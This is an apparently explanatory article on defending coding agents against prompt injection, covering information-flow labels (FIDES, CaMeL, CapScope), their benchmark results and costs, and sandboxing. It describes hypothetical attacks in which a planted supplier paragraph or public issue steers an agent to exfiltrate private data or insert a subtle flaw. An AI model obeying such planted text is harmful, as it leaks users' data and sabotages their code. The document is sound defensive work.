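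Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe FIDES, which Microsoft researchers built. Each piece of data gets two labels. One records whether its source is trusted, and the other records who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result counts as untrusted if either piece was, and only people who could read both may read it:

- trusted + untrusted = untrusted
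- readers {A, B, C} and readers {B, C, D} = readers {B, C}

Before the agent takes an action with consequences, such as sending a message, FIDES checks these labels against a policy. A typical policy blocks the action if untrusted text could have influenced the decision to take it. In *ferry-times*, the developer's request would be labeled trusted and the supplier's document untrusted. The paragraph could still lead the model to request a message to the outside address, but FIDES would block it.

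A simple version of this scheme soon becomes useless, because one untrusted document makes the rest of the conversation untrusted. FIDES therefore gives the main model only a name that stands for the document, which the model can pass to a tool without reading the contents. To get a fact from the document, the main model can send a question to a second model that has no tools. FIDES can also restrict the answer to a narrow form, such as yes or no, so that an attacker controls only one bit, which is too little to carry a hidden instruction.

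Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted attacks. An ordinary agent running OpenAI's GPT-4o without policy checks carried out 152 attacks, after the researchers removed misjudged cases. No agent carried out a genuine attack with the checks on. The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed when there were no attacks.

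| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Messaging in Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

On average, FIDES completed about eight percentage points more of the tasks than the ordinary agent with the same checks, but far fewer than the unprotected agent. With a better model, OpenAI's o1, its advantage over the ordinary agent with checks rose to 16 points.

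The zero in the security results depends on correct labels. The researchers knew in advance where the attacks would be, and they marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the test used it. A company can't label a supplier's document this way because it doesn't know where the attacks will be.

Many of the banking tasks failed because they required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, and FIDES blocked the resulting payment or account change, as intended. These failures are especially relevant to coding because a developer also wants an agent to follow `AGENTS.md`, and to change the import code when the supplier's document describes a new format. In both cases, untrusted text is supposed to influence a consequential action.

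CaMeL, by Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, separates planning from reading more strictly. One model receives the user's request and writes a short program that lists the steps. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from untrusted text while the program runs. An interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks it before every tool call. Text in a document can therefore change a value in the program but can't add a step. In the revised version of the paper, CaMeL solved 77% of AgentDojo's tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an undefended system.

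Writing the program first is harder when the task is to diagnose a problem. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the method to groups of agents, the planning model has to know the structure of each tool's result before it sees one. The researchers had to add full descriptions of these structures to their test tools. A calendar tool returns the same fields every time. A failing build can print almost anything, and the right next step depends on what it prints.

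### The price in tokens

These designs need extra calls to a model, and developers pay for models by the token, a short piece of text. Estimates of the extra token use vary widely with the task. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that, on the median AgentDojo task, CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

The cost difference between the two systems was larger when agents operated a computer through its screen. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that 17 such tasks cost $5.40 with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES. Because these tasks were screen-based, the figures are weak evidence of what FIDES would cost in a code editor.

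Later versions can also use fewer tokens than an undefended agent. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) compares two designs on the same model. In one, the main model used 7.5 times as many tokens as the undefended agent, not counting savings from caching. The other, based on CaMeL, used about a fifth as many tokens in total as the undefended agent because it planned only once. According to the paper, these figures are hard to compare.

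### Who assigns the labels

Some of this research has reached products. Microsoft added FIDES to its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents, and announced it in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). Microsoft still describes the feature as experimental in its documentation. Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes similar experimental support in Copilot CLI, though not yet for all tools, and new labels in the MCP server that agents use to read GitHub.

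These labels address an attack that researchers had demonstrated about a year earlier. A stranger opens an issue (a public report or request) in a company's public repository, asking for a comment that includes information from a private repository. An employee's agent, which can read both repositories, handles the issue and posts the private information publicly. With labels, the agent's context is marked both untrusted and private, and the policy prevents the agent from posting publicly.

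GitHub's MCP server assigns these labels by repository, treating everything from a public repository as untrusted and everything from a private one as trusted. The supplier's document in *ferry-times* would therefore wrongly count as trusted, just as it does in VS Code, although the label now follows the text through the conversation.

GitHub has a finer system for its Agentic Workflows, which run agents on GitHub's servers. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* sets out five levels, based on who wrote an item and whether a maintainer has endorsed it. Merged work ranks highest and content from blocked users lowest. The project's owner chooses a minimum level, and GitHub removes anything below it before the model sees it. A maintainer can raise or lower the level of a single comment with an emoji reaction.

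This suits a popular open-source project, where strangers write comments and maintainers decide what to accept. In *tide-tables*, a stranger's issue could stay hidden from an agent until the maintainer approved it. The approach doesn't help with the supplier's document, which gets the highest level once the colleague's change reaches the main branch. The colleague probably checked that the document described the right gauge, which doesn't require looking for instructions to an agent. GitHub Next also warns that an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account gets the maintainer's level.

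Another approach is to treat all repository text as untrusted. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a permission system for coding agents. Before an agent reads any file, a separate model call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files and commands the task will need, and CapScope fixes those permissions for the session. If the agent hands part of the work to a subagent, the subagent gets only the permissions for that part. Text in `AGENTS.md` can still lead an agent to request more permissions, but CapScope denies the request.

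The researchers planted instructions in five kinds of repository text while agents repaired small Python programs. The planted action ran in 3 of 75 attempts with CapScope, compared with 33 to 47 of 75 under the three other arrangements. Agents completed 68 repairs with CapScope and 68 to 72 with the others, so the protection had little effect on repairs in these tasks. Bouras and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with permission to change the import code can still follow an instruction to put a flaw there.

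The mechanisms described so far would classify the supplier's document as follows:

| Mechanism | Classification | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Workspace Trust | Trusted | The folder is on the user's list |
| Git history | Work of the colleague | The colleague made the commit |
| Mark of the Web | No mark after a clone | Git doesn't store it |
| GitHub's MCP server | Private and trusted | The repository is private |
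| GitHub's integrity filtering | Merged, the highest level | The change is on the main branch |
| CapScope | Untrusted | All repository text is untrusted |

To do better, the company would have to record the document's origin when it arrives and keep that record in the repository. The record would also have to carry over to anything the agent writes from the document. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) points out that models can lose labels when they paraphrase and combine what they read. If an agent summarizes the supplier's document in a code comment, the next agent may read that comment as the company's own. The company could avoid this by labeling everything derived from the document as untrusted, but that label could soon cover much of the repository.

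A system with more than two levels of trust may block less useful work. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) proposes four levels for coding agents. After reading a public issue, an agent could still run the project's tests in a sandbox, but it couldn't open an unrestricted shell or use the network. This suits bug fixing better than a complete block, since the developer needs the tests to run but rarely needs a new network connection.

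### Limiting the damage without asking

Isolation works without anyone having to decide whether a passage is trustworthy, because a sandbox applies the same limits to a command whether the developer, the maintainer or the supplier's paragraph caused it. Those limits still apply if the user trusted the folder by mistake or approved a command without reading it.

VS Code's agent sandbox uses the operating system to limit which files and network addresses an agent's terminal commands, and any programs they start, can reach. It can protect the folder that holds the developer's login keys, for example. The user has to turn the sandbox on, but it then stays on even if the user has allowed every tool call without confirmation. Microsoft calls it a preview on macOS and Linux and experimental on Windows.

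Its default leaves outgoing network access open, so a sandboxed command in *ferry-times* that can read the customer records could still send them to the outside address. The developer has to restrict the network separately. By default, Zed is stricter and runs its agent terminal in a sandbox that blocks network requests and writing outside the project. To do either, the agent has to ask the user for an exception and give a reason.

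A process sandbox also covers only some of what an agent does. VS Code's agent reads and edits files with tools that run outside the sandbox, under separate permission checks. Anthropic likewise says that Claude Code sandboxes shell commands but runs its file tools, MCP servers and hooks outside the sandbox. VS Code's security documentation describes its own sandbox as an added layer, not a security boundary in its own right.

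Since spring 2026, VS Code has also been able to run local MCP servers in a sandbox. It approves these servers' tool calls automatically because they run in a controlled environment. The sandbox can keep a server from reading the developer's keys, but the server can still return text that misleads the agent into using another tool.

The disposable virtual machine that Microsoft recommends for interview assignments provides more isolation because it isolates the editor, its extensions, the agent and the project's own programs. The developer can trust the folder there and let an agent read everything without first judging the author. Where sandboxing isn't available, VS Code's documentation also suggests cloud sessions, which run the agent on a remote machine. A container is a weaker substitute if it shares folders with the host, but VS Code automatically trusts a folder when it attaches to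 a container.

Isolating an agent protects only data outside its environment. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup*, a guide to confining coding agents, warns that an agent's file-reading tool will still expose a secret stored in the project. In *ferry-times*, the agent may need customer records to test the import code, so the developer could replace the real records with invented ones in the isolated copy. For login credentials, the University of Cambridge's *Docker sandboxes for agentic AI* describes a setup that stores the agent's session token on the host, where a compromised sandbox can't take it. The university also recommends starting with a network profile that allows common development services and blocks everything else.

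Even a short list of permitted addresses can let data out if one of them accepts uploads. Docker cautions that the default list for its agent sandboxes contains broad wildcards.

Files that an agent writes in a sandbox can also cause harm outside it, because the developer has to take them out to use them, and some later run on the developer's own machine. The files Docker lists are editor tasks, build files, agent settings and Git hooks, which are scripts that Git runs at set points. The usual command for reviewing changes doesn't show Git hooks, so the developer has to check them separately. Zed stops its agent's sandboxed commands from adding hooks by never letting them write to Git's own folder.

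Ordinary source code has no such simple rule. If the supplier's paragraph had included an instruction to add a subtle flaw to the import code, the agent could have done so inside the sandbox, without using the network or touching a protected file. The flaw would have done its damage after the company released the program. A label, unlike a sandbox, might have warned the reviewer that an outsider's text had influenced the change, but somebody would still have had to read the code.
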